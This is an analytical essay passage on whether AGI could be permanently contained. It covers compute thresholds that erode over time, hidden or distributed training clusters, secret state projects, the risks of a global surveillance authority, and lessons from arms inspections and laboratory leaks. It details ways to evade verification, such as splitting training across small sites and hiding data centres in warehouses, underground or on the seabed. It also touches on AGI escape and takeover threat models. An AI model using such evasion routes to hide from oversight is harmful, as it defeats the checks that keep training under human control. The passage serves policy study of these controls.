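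An old model can also become more capable without any training if someone finds a better way to prompt it. The agreement's definition of training methods excludes prompting, and the Technical Body would only monitor such discoveries. This gap grows with every release of a model as capable as GLM-5.2.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

A compute threshold stays fixed while the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, an estimate based mostly on models from before 2024. Newer estimates are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a central rate of about sixfold a year, though different models of the data give anything from no fall to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's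 *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers tenfold or more possible, but notes that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold.

Suppose that training a dangerous AGI takes 10^27 calculations when the agreement begins. The ban on runs above 10^24 then leaves a thousandfold margin. If the requirement falls by a factor r every year, the margin disappears after log(1,000) ÷ log(r) years. The table shows this time for several values of r, along with the time until the requirement falls to 10^22, below which nobody needs permission.

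| Yearly fall in calculations needed | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The last column gives the time by which 16 undeclared H100s could train the dangerous system in a week. The starting figure of 10^27 is an assumption, and a lower one would shorten all these times.

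MIRI's research ban is meant to slow the fall. If it brought the yearly rate down to 1.5-fold, the thousandfold margin would last about 17 years. That might be long enough for a temporary halt, but permanent containment would need the rate to drop to almost nothing and stay there. The ban would also have to cover training data, since Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. MIRI's approved list does include methods of selecting and generating data.

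*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some evidence that small training runs benefit less from better algorithms. At around 10^16 calculations, ten years of progress may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. This favors low thresholds, but the finding may not carry over, because 10^16 is a millionth of the lowest limit in MIRI's agreement. The paper also attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically, to one design change, the move to the transformer. If progress comes mainly in jumps like this, a threshold that has looked safe for years could fail with almost no warning.

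All three designs allow the authority to keep lowering the thresholds, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. According to MIRI, an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a limit of one or two H100s would begin to affect ordinary households. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and are certain that doing so would be morally undesirable.

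Better chips make the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the work a chip can do per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued while the calculations needed for training fell sixfold each year, a training run that draws 130 megawatts today would need only about 150 kilowatts after three years, too little for a satellite to pick out.

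### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also hide a project by splitting training across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections for hidden clusters become less effective as developers get better at this. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still expose such a project.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate for inspections. If about 130 clusters of 16 chips were hidden among roughly 235,000 possible sites in the United States, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

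Inspectors would have a much harder job under MIRI's rules. With 20 randomly chosen challenge inspections a year, foreign inspectors would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one of the 130 clusters. They would follow leads instead of choosing at random, and the host government could search as often as it liked, but rival governments would have to trust its results. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s is also legal on its own, so inspectors who found one would still have to prove that it was working with the others.

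Inspectors might also be too slow. If the chips were H100s, and the 130 clusters worked together only a tenth as efficiently as a single large one, they would pass 10^24 calculations in about eight weeks. Even at 3,000 inspections a year, the chance of finding a cluster in that time is a little over one in five. A later discovery might lead to arrests, but the weights would already exist.

### Secret state projects

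A government that wanted to cheat could obstruct the search on its own territory, so other governments would have to rely on what they could learn from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. One per cent of that million, if they were as powerful as H100s, could exceed MIRI's limit in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

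*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding a data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, though nobody can rule it out. Satellites can find large buildings, power lines and waste heat. But Epoch AI told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many data centres using less than 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. It added that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. A state could also avoid the electricity grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate enough power for 100,000 H100s.

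*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that a wealthy state could power and cool 100,000 H100s on the seabed but would struggle to maintain them. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many such faults need a technician. Heat from the site would be hard to detect, but the building work would be easier to spot because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely hiding places.

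However, their reassurance applies to huge projects, and small ones could also exceed MIRI's limit. A thousand H100s could pass it in 12 days. At the fault rate Meta experienced, they would be interrupted only five or six times in that period. A state could run a project of that size in an ordinary warehouse instead of on the seabed.

Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for detecting a cluster of 1,000 chips and as no help with one of 100. They rate only mandatory reports, supply-chain records and whistleblowers as very useful for clusters of every size the agreement covers. But a cheating government would falsify its reports, smuggled chips may not appear in the records, and a small project needs few people, whom a government can choose for their loyalty.

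## Arguments about giving one authority the power to watch everyone

A government that can hide a thousand chips in a warehouse can also refuse to let foreign inspectors in. People who want permanent containment may therefore call for an authority that no government can refuse, with the right to inspect any site and the force to act on what it finds. They then have to explain why such an authority would be less dangerous than an escaped AGI.

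### The case for a single enforcer

Good coverage in most countries achieves little if one released AGI can defeat the policy. Suppose each of 200 states has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its territory free of secret projects for ten years. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 200 succeed is about 13 per cent. A single authority would apply one standard everywhere, instead of relying on 200 governments that differ widely in competence and honesty.

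Rivals also distrust each other's inspectors. If American inspectors accused China of running a secret project, China could dismiss the accusation as a pretext, and other countries might not know whom to believe. An inspector who answers to every country has less reason to lie, and a state can show that inspector its sites without handing its secrets directly to a rival.

A single body could also act faster. A thousand H100s could pass MIRI's training limit in 12 days. A council of rivals that decides by consensus might spend that long arguing over the evidence, while a director with the power to act could respond the same day.

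Speed is the only one of these advantages that clearly depends on having a single body. Several overlapping inspectorates could provide the same coverage. A world inspectorate would have to recruit its staff from individual countries, so governments would still suspect inspectors from rival countries. A quick decision from outside matters mainly for secret or defiant projects, where somebody has to choose between sanctions and force. When a contained system misbehaves, the people on site have to stop it within minutes and can't wait for a world body.

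### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for watching everyone is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although it is about dangerous technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

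The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of all people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He calls the world semi-anarchic because states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and because nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

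Bostrom finds milder remedies insufficient. Secrets leak, or other people rediscover them. Punishment doesn't deter someone who wants everyone to die. He guesses that even halving the number of such people would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from technologies that anyone can use, because nobody knows how few people could cause a catastrophe with a new technology, and one might be enough. General protection would therefore require policing that catches almost anyone preparing a catastrophe, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

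Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag", and says in a note that the name is meant to sound Orwellian.

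AGI doesn't yet fit this argument very well. Bostrom distinguishes dangers that almost anyone could unleash from those in which a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something destructive, and he gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible example of the second. He is unsure that watching citizens would help in that case and thinks it could worsen conflict between states. So as long as building an AGI takes large numbers of chips, his argument supports treaties and inspections much more than the tags. It would support the tags if people could build an AGI on household computers, which is a real possibility because the cost of training is falling.

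He also qualifies his argument in ways that critics sometimes overlook. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument gives one reason for surveillance and global governance, and that reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. He says almost nothing about the reasons against them, because people already know those well, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He suggests that people might start with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the staff of certain laboratories.

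He also limits his argument to the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Almost everybody condemns mass murder, but well-known companies are openly trying to build AGI, and some governments encourage them. An authority that banned AGI's release would be enforcing a rule that many people reject, and would probably need far more coercion as a result.

One reason Bostrom gives for building the system early is that it would take many years, while a new danger might leave only days or hours to respond. States could build the capacity and leave it mostly unused, though he concedes that "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But a frightened government might also remove the safeguards from a careful system that was already running.

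### Replies to Bostrom

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to find. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If creeping totalitarianism radicalises people like her, the authority will see a growing threat and watch everyone more closely, which will radicalise still more people.

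A novel can't show how large this effect is, and Ćirković calls for more research. Still, the worry applies with some force to AGI, because AI researchers are the people best able to build one in secret, and a containment authority would restrict their work and question them about it.

Ćirković also wants experts to map possible technologies in advance, so that they can identify the dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. This is partly done for AGI, since people know roughly which chips and research to watch. Ćirković offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

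Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether anyone could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning it would have very strong guarantees, mathematical ones where possible. He points out that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try.

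Nielsen is surprised that Apple and the US National Security Agency seem to have done so little harm to individuals compared with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, since Apple knows much more about its customers than the Stasi knew about most citizens. But Apple can't imprison anyone, and its customers can buy another phone, whereas nobody could leave the jurisdiction of a worldwide authority. He also says that surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does, which would make it hard to add the competition he thinks has been missing.

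A more basic objection is that a government with the power to prevent a disaster may not use it to do so. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels although they know the damage this causes and could stop. An authority also has to stay in power to do its job, so its officials could easily come to treat any threat to the authority as a threat to humanity. Bostrom acknowledges part of this when he warns that a world institution might drift from the public interest more easily than a national government.

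### Policing by narrow AI

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, describes a surveillance system in which AI does most of the watching. He argues that nobody can prove a self-improving AI is safe, so good engineering practice is not to build one, but people may need a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building one. He proposes using narrow AI, which is strong at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. A worldwide "AI Police" would have tools in every research centre capable of dangerous work and would look for early signs of forbidden projects. It would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots.

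Turchin thinks the most likely route to such a system begins with an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, probably American or Chinese. The agency would gain a decisive lead through narrow AI and use it to take over the world. It would then set up the surveillance and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along a safe path. He writes that "the plan is not what we recommend" and that there is nothing good about it. He would much prefer states to form a United Nations committee on global risks, though he expects the committee would also need an AI police.

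Turchin warns that the lead might last no more than a year, and that a state that overestimated it could start a world war. A successful takeover could produce a totalitarian government, or a "mafia-state" whose officials use its AI for private profit. He thinks whoever took over the world would more likely be pursuing nationalist or sectarian aims than AI safety. The system might also leave nobody watching the people in charge. Turchin suggests that universal transparency or a network without a centre might solve this, but he doesn't work out either idea.

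The plan also relies on the outdated assumption that narrow AI will stay ahead of general AI. In late 2026, the best tools for reading code and transcripts are general models, like the one METR used to study the Hugging Face attack. An AI police force made of such models might need its own exemption from containment, and it would have access to every important research centre in the world.

### How the authority could go wrong

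The authority's leaders could deliberately misuse its surveillance powers. An authority that reads developers' code and messages can also spy on journalists, political opponents and foreign governments. Until now, rulers have needed many people to help with repression. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and may stop supporting a government that badly harms the population they come from. Automated forces could remove both limits, and AI might let a state predict and shut down protests before they put pressure on it.

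A faction could also seize an honestly run authority. Traditional coups need many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group could carry one out with highly advanced AI. In its example, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model without proper oversight. Strict containment would create a rather similar situation by limiting access to a few vetted users. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over an AI-controlled military, including backdoors, cyberattacks and hidden instructions from insiders. Leaders already in office could also use such forces to seize full control. These scenarios don't establish how likely a takeover is.

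A worldwide seizure of power might be impossible to undo. A tyrant who rules one country has to deal with other countries, and people can sometimes flee. Bostrom writes that the capture of a world government could be "game over for political progress", because the captured government might never allow the experiments that would reveal something better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, partly by shaping regulation. A containment authority would already be the regulator, and it would have an excuse to stay in place because permanent containment needs permanent enforcement.

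The authority's mandate could widen even if nobody seized control of it. Bostrom argues for the Panopticon only as a way to prevent catastrophes, but he expects it to save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. A government that owned such a system would find it very hard to ignore burglary and tax fraud. An authority acting in good faith could also widen its reach, because as AI training became cheaper, it would be drawn to extend its monitoring from large data centres towards private computers.

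Finally, a single authority can be wrong without anyone noticing. It might miss a secret project, or mistake medical research for an attempt to build an AGI and close the laboratory. If the evidence were secret, outsiders couldn't check the decision. A frightened public might tolerate such mistakes more readily. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

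All of these dangers would be greater if the authority held the most capable AI, either because it ran the only legal container or because it needed AI for its inspections. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the related possibility that the leading AGI project could become a de facto world government if AI progress were very fast, sustained and concentrated. It describes a private company as least likely to reach that position, because the company's government has far more force and can monitor it. This check would not apply to a worldwide containment authority, which would have no government above it.

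Containing the AGI wouldn't remove this danger. It couldn't act on its own, but officials who wanted to stay in power could still ask it for advice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread control of AI is automatically safer, and that the result depends on accountability, institutional limits and whether people can contest decisions. A race between companies and states could also end with one of them in charge.

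### How much risk of tyranny would be acceptable

Nobody knows how likely a containment authority is to become tyrannical. If tyranny would be exactly as bad as a disastrous escape, the authority's supporters have to believe that it removes more risk of escape than it adds risk of tyranny. Suppose, using invented figures, that the authority cuts the yearly risk of escape from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. It then does net harm if its own yearly risk of becoming tyrannical is above 0.7 per cent. At exactly that rate, the risk of tyranny over 30 years is 1 − 0.993^30, or about 19 per cent, and the chance of at least one of the two disasters is about 26 per cent, the same as the chance of an escape with no authority.

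The table shows how the limit changes with one's view of how bad tyranny would be.

| Tyranny compared with a disastrous escape | Highest acceptable yearly risk of tyranny | The same risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 7% | 89% |
| Half as bad | 1.4% | 34% |
| Equally bad | 0.7% | 19% |
| Twice as bad | 0.35% | 10% |

People who expect an escaped AGI to kill everyone will tend towards the top of the table, because the subjects of a tyranny are at least alive and might one day overthrow it. People who expect most escapes to be survivable, and who think AI could make a tyranny permanent, will tend towards the bottom. Much of the disagreement about a single authority is probably about how bad an escape or a tyranny would be, rather than how well the authority would work.

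The calculation also leaves out the risk of tyranny without the authority. If an uncontrolled race had a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of ending in tyranny, and the authority stopped the race, the limit in the equal case would rise from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent. But if the authority cut the risk of escape only to 0.8 per cent, the original 0.7 per cent limit would fall to 0.2 per cent.

Observing a single authority couldn't show soon enough to be useful that the risk of tyranny was low. By the rule applied earlier to containers, it would take about 430 years without tyranny to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 0.7 per cent. Evidence about containers accumulates faster because 500 of them provide 500 years of combined experience every year.

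### More than one monitor

Dividing the authority is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of tyranny by more than it raises the risk of an escape. In the example above, a single authority at the limit has a combined yearly risk of 1 per cent. Suppose a divided one is slower and cuts the risk of escape only to 0.5 per cent, but has a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical. Its combined risk is 0.7 per cent, so it is the better choice even though it is worse at containment.

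*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) favors several centres of authority with overlapping jurisdictions, because the overlap makes the system more resilient. The overlap helps less if the centres tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations. Together they miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same violations. For a correlation r between their errors, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate to 1.9 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent.

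National monitors would probably share many errors. They would consult the same records of chip sales and might use the same AI model to read transcripts, so one forged record or one flaw in the model could mislead them all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, raises a similar concern. The experts named AI developers and governance bodies as the most responsible for dealing with the risks, but the study warns that the two could weaken together instead of compensating for each other.

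Rival states have different motives, so an American monitor would be unlikely to deliberately ignore a Chinese violation. But the two governments might agree to exempt military projects from monitoring.

Multiple monitors also need a rule for disagreements, and every rule has a drawback. Suppose two monitors make independent errors, and each misses 10 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of lawful projects. If either monitor can stop a project, they miss only 1 per cent of violations but wrongly stop almost 10 per cent of lawful projects. If both must agree, they wrongly stop only 0.25 per cent of lawful projects but miss 19 per cent of violations, almost twice as many as one monitor alone. Requiring both to agree protects people against abuse but makes containment less reliable. MIRI's agreement mixes the two rules, because a challenge inspection needs consensus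 but any member with credible evidence may attack a facility as a last resort.

The choice of members also matters. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for a coalition of democracies over a single democracy, because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks. It also argues that leaders of democracies seldom want authoritarian rule. This is reasonable, but one crisis or political movement can affect several democracies at once. A coalition without China would also have trouble inspecting some of the places it most needed to inspect. Forethought published the work in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

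### Divided powers, limited data and expiry dates

An authority can also divide its powers internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes in detail how an American government project to build AGI could do this, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Different people would measure risks and manage them. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and anyone who raised a safety concern would be entitled to have it resolved. The project would also plan its response to an internal power grab.

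A containment authority could adopt most of this, but no world legislature exists to empower the board or defend it against the director. Separate offices may also be less independent than they look. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control of AI-dependent forces, concludes that dividing coercive power helps only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery.

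To apply that test, one would list each way outsiders could regain control, such as a court order, a power cut or a refusal by staff, and then find the smallest group able to block all of them. If the same AI system delivers the court's orders, controls the electricity and can replace the staff, the people who run that system could block all three by themselves.

Each extra approval also makes the authority slower and less reliable. If three offices must all approve an action, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of making the right decision in time, the authority will act in only 86 per cent of real emergencies. Better communication can reduce the delay, but the three offices would still have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a critical warning to reach the White House from nine and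 a half hours to less than one. A similar system could have helped OpenAI in 2026, when warnings about its agents took weeks to reach the right people.

Limits on access to data would reduce what an abusive official could do. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information that a decision requires. In another variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymous recording, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. He sees no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and resists misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

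For AGI, the simplest limit on surveillance would be to collect data about chips and electricity, not people. This would preserve most people's privacy while AGI projects remain large, but it would be much less reliable against small projects, which inspectors can rarely find without information about people. Getting permission from several parties also takes time, since all of them have to be reachable and willing in an emergency.

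States might set up the authority for ten years at a time and require a new vote to continue it, which would give people a regular chance to end it if it had abused its powers. But permanent containment would fail if the authority lapsed. If each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that five in a row succeed is only 77 per cent, and governments that expected a vote to fail might start secret projects beforehand.

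An expiry date also would not stop an authority that refuses to give up power. Bostrom quotes a warning that an architecture of surveillance, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle". States would therefore have to remove the equipment as well as let the law lapse, and somebody outside the authority would need the power to make sure the equipment was removed.

### Many states with a hand on the switch

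A multi-sovereign design from 2026 tries to combine one strong authority with many states able to stop it. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop AGI there. Nobody could do such work elsewhere. The organisation could cut violators off from its models and then from computing power. Heavier penalties would require larger majorities.

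Member states would have their own means of enforcement. A minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off chips remotely. If the wrong people gained control of the organisation and the switches failed, any state with suitable weapons could attack the sites without anyone's permission.

The minority rule, which lets 30 per cent of the members order a shutdown, is an ingenious answer to the problem of consensus. The backers of a dangerous project would need more than 70 per cent of the members to protect it, and one hostile state couldn't shut everything down alone. The rule makes it easier to stop work than to continue, which suits containment because a needless shutdown usually does less harm than an escape. But a bloc with 30 per cent of the votes could threaten a shutdown to win unrelated concessions. And if the authority's monitoring software ran on the same chips, a shutdown would also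 turn off the surveillance.

Military force is the fastest and least reliable of these checks. It doesn't depend on the organisation's software or on a vote, so it could still work after a takeover. However, Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step alone, one of them probably will, even if the step is very unwise. If ten states each had a 1 per cent chance per year of attacking on mistaken evidence, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about 63 per cent. A mistaken strike on a site that several nuclear powers share could start a war. Military force would also protect states unequally, since a small country without long-range missiles would have only its vote.

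The design doesn't aim at permanent containment. As conditions became more stable, states would regain more computing power and run the organisation's AI for approved purposes, and they would share the technologies it produced. These benefits give states a reason to hand over their chips. An authority that promised never to release an AGI would have less to offer and might have to rely more on force.

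## What arms inspectors, laboratories and intelligence agencies have shown

Several organisations have done part of the work that containing every AGI would require, though none has tried to do all of it. Arms inspectors have searched hostile countries for secret weapons, and laboratories have spent decades trying to keep dangerous germs from escaping. Intelligence agencies have gathered data on whole populations under rules meant to restrain the agencies.

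### Iraq's hidden programme

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year before 1991 and missed a large nuclear weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most states to build such weapons, and had promised to declare all its nuclear material. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the visits covered only the declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre, little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but the agency had no hard information.

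The agency's rules made this failure likely. The IAEA Bulletin (1999) later acknowledged that the system relied on a tacit assumption that each state had declared everything. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to specified points in declared facilities, where they checked that no declared material was missing. These checks would not detect a separate project that used only undeclared uranium.

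The United States knew more than the inspectors did. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, gives the example of a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, which American aircraft bombed on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. Washington knew that the plant was secretly producing refined uranium ore, but the IAEA did not.

After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone, but the first team found mostly stripped buildings and burned records. The team did notice that a site at Tarmiya, which Iraq claimed was a transformer factory, had a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

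The second team knew which military camp held the magnets, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days and moved the equipment. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. A few days later Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

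So the inspectors succeeded once they had foreign intelligence, gave no notice and could go where they liked. MIRI's agreement would give a host 24 hours to admit inspectors. That might be acceptable for finding chips, because thousands of chips take time to move, but it would be far too long for finding weights. Iraq failed to blow up some of its magnets because the metal was too thick, whereas a developer can erase a file, or send a copy elsewhere, in minutes.

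Reform was slow. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and lets inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at short notice. Signing is voluntary, and by December 1999, eight years after the discoveries in Iraq, the protocol was in force in only eight states. Many more have joined since, but an AI authority would need to move faster, because a fixed compute threshold could lose its safety margin in about four years.

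An inspectorate can also lose powers that it does not use. The IAEA has long had the right to demand a "special inspection" of a place that a state has not declared, but it is reluctant to do so because a demand could cause a major diplomatic crisis. Kelley knows of only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and considers the right forfeited. A containment authority might avoid this problem by routinely using its strongest powers on friendly states as well as suspected ones, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation.

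### Inspections that reached the right answer

South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them, and it invited the IAEA to check. Kelley, the only weapons engineer on the agency's staff, investigated the claim. South Africa granted every request to visit other sites and withheld only the names of its foreign suppliers and details of its military delivery systems. As far as the inspectors could determine, everything it had declared about its weapons was true.

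The weapons side of the IAEA's investigation in South Africa took about 30 person-days of fieldwork, and the uranium accounts took hundreds. The agency had a clear picture within six months, but it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. By then it had lost its daily inspection files. Some were found in 2008, but someone shredded them. Permanent containment of AGI would depend on records that outlast the people who made them, and the IAEA's inspection files did not last twenty years.

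South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it, so its case mainly shows that inspection can confirm an honest declaration. Iraq in 2003 was a harder test because the government had lied for years before it began to cooperate in the hope of preventing an invasion. By then the IAEA had a large, experienced team working on Iraq, and Kelley reports that the team thoroughly documented that the country had no nuclear programme. Kelley was one of the inspectors, so he is judging his own side's work, but American search teams reached the same conclusion after the war.

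The United States and its allies had invaded anyway. An inspectorate can therefore be competent, get the right answer and still fail to stop a powerful state that has decided to attack. This is a problem for the last resort in MIRI's agreement, because the members who judge whether the evidence justifies an attack may be the ones who want to attack.

Inspectors can also spread the knowledge they are trying to control. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency to verify cuts in nuclear material without learning weapon designs. Engineers built "information barriers", machines designed to measure the material and show only whether it passed. The three parties declared the project a success but never used the system, partly because they judged the risk of a leak too high. An inspector who reads a developer's training code might learn how to build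 an AGI and take that knowledge home.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but gives nobody the job of checking compliance. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. According to Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, the effort ended in December 2001 when, less than two hours before a conference was due to close, the American delegation demanded that the negotiating group lose its mandate. Dando and Whitby (2025) still consider a rapid strengthening of the convention unlikely.

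The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it started a huge new weapons programme at about the time it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision partly to a biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for genetics because Soviet biology was far behind the West's. He probably won over the leadership by arguing that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons, even though President Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in 1969. An AI researcher could make the same case for a secret AGI project, and leaders might accept it even if the rival had publicly promised not to build AGI.

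The Soviet biological weapons programme operated for about 17 years before the West had convincing evidence of it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed the resulting outbreak on tainted meat. American and British intelligence collected a lot of information in the following years, but Western leaders confronted Moscow only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

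Soviet officials also deceived one another. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal papers from the months after the defection. When the foreign ministry suggested telling the West a little more, the defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials, and the ministry backed down. In May 1990 a senior official sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. A head of government misled in the same way may sincerely assure inspectors that there is no secret AGI project.

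American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, described the visits in a chapter of the same yearbook as Rissanen's account. Negotiations over access had lasted so long that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one, officials used a supposed quarantine to keep visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another, officials contradicted technicians who had admitted working on smallpox. The visitors left more suspicious than before, but without an admission.

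President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its non-military biological sites. It never opened the military ones, and the arrangement collapsed. According to Zilinskas, senior Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the programme broke the law.

Both this case and Iraq's suggest that the best way to find a secret project is through people who know about it. The asylum that MIRI's agreement offers to whistleblowers may therefore be among its most useful provisions, but it can't be relied on to expose a project quickly. In 17 years, a hidden project with the computing power of 2026 could train and copy a great many models.

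### Leaks from secure laboratories

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs have airlocks, filtered ventilation and low air pressure that draws air inwards, but germs still get out. After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) counts six such escapes, four of them from a single laboratory in China. In Singapore, somebody had contaminated a sample of another virus with SARS, and the investigation found poorly trained staff, bad records and faulty equipment.

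The Beijing infections came to light in April 2004, after a nurse who had treated one of the researchers fell ill. Nine people caught the disease in that outbreak and one died. Four escapes from one building also show why it is risky to treat failures as independent, since whatever went wrong the first time had not been fixed by the next.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared a site. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, so investigators could trace it to the site within days. The virus had leaked from a damaged waste pipe. An official review found that the people responsible had known for years that the pipes were old but had not agreed on who would pay to replace them. The government department that licensed the site was also one of its main customers.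 If a containment authority paid for its own container, it would have a similar reason to put off repairs.

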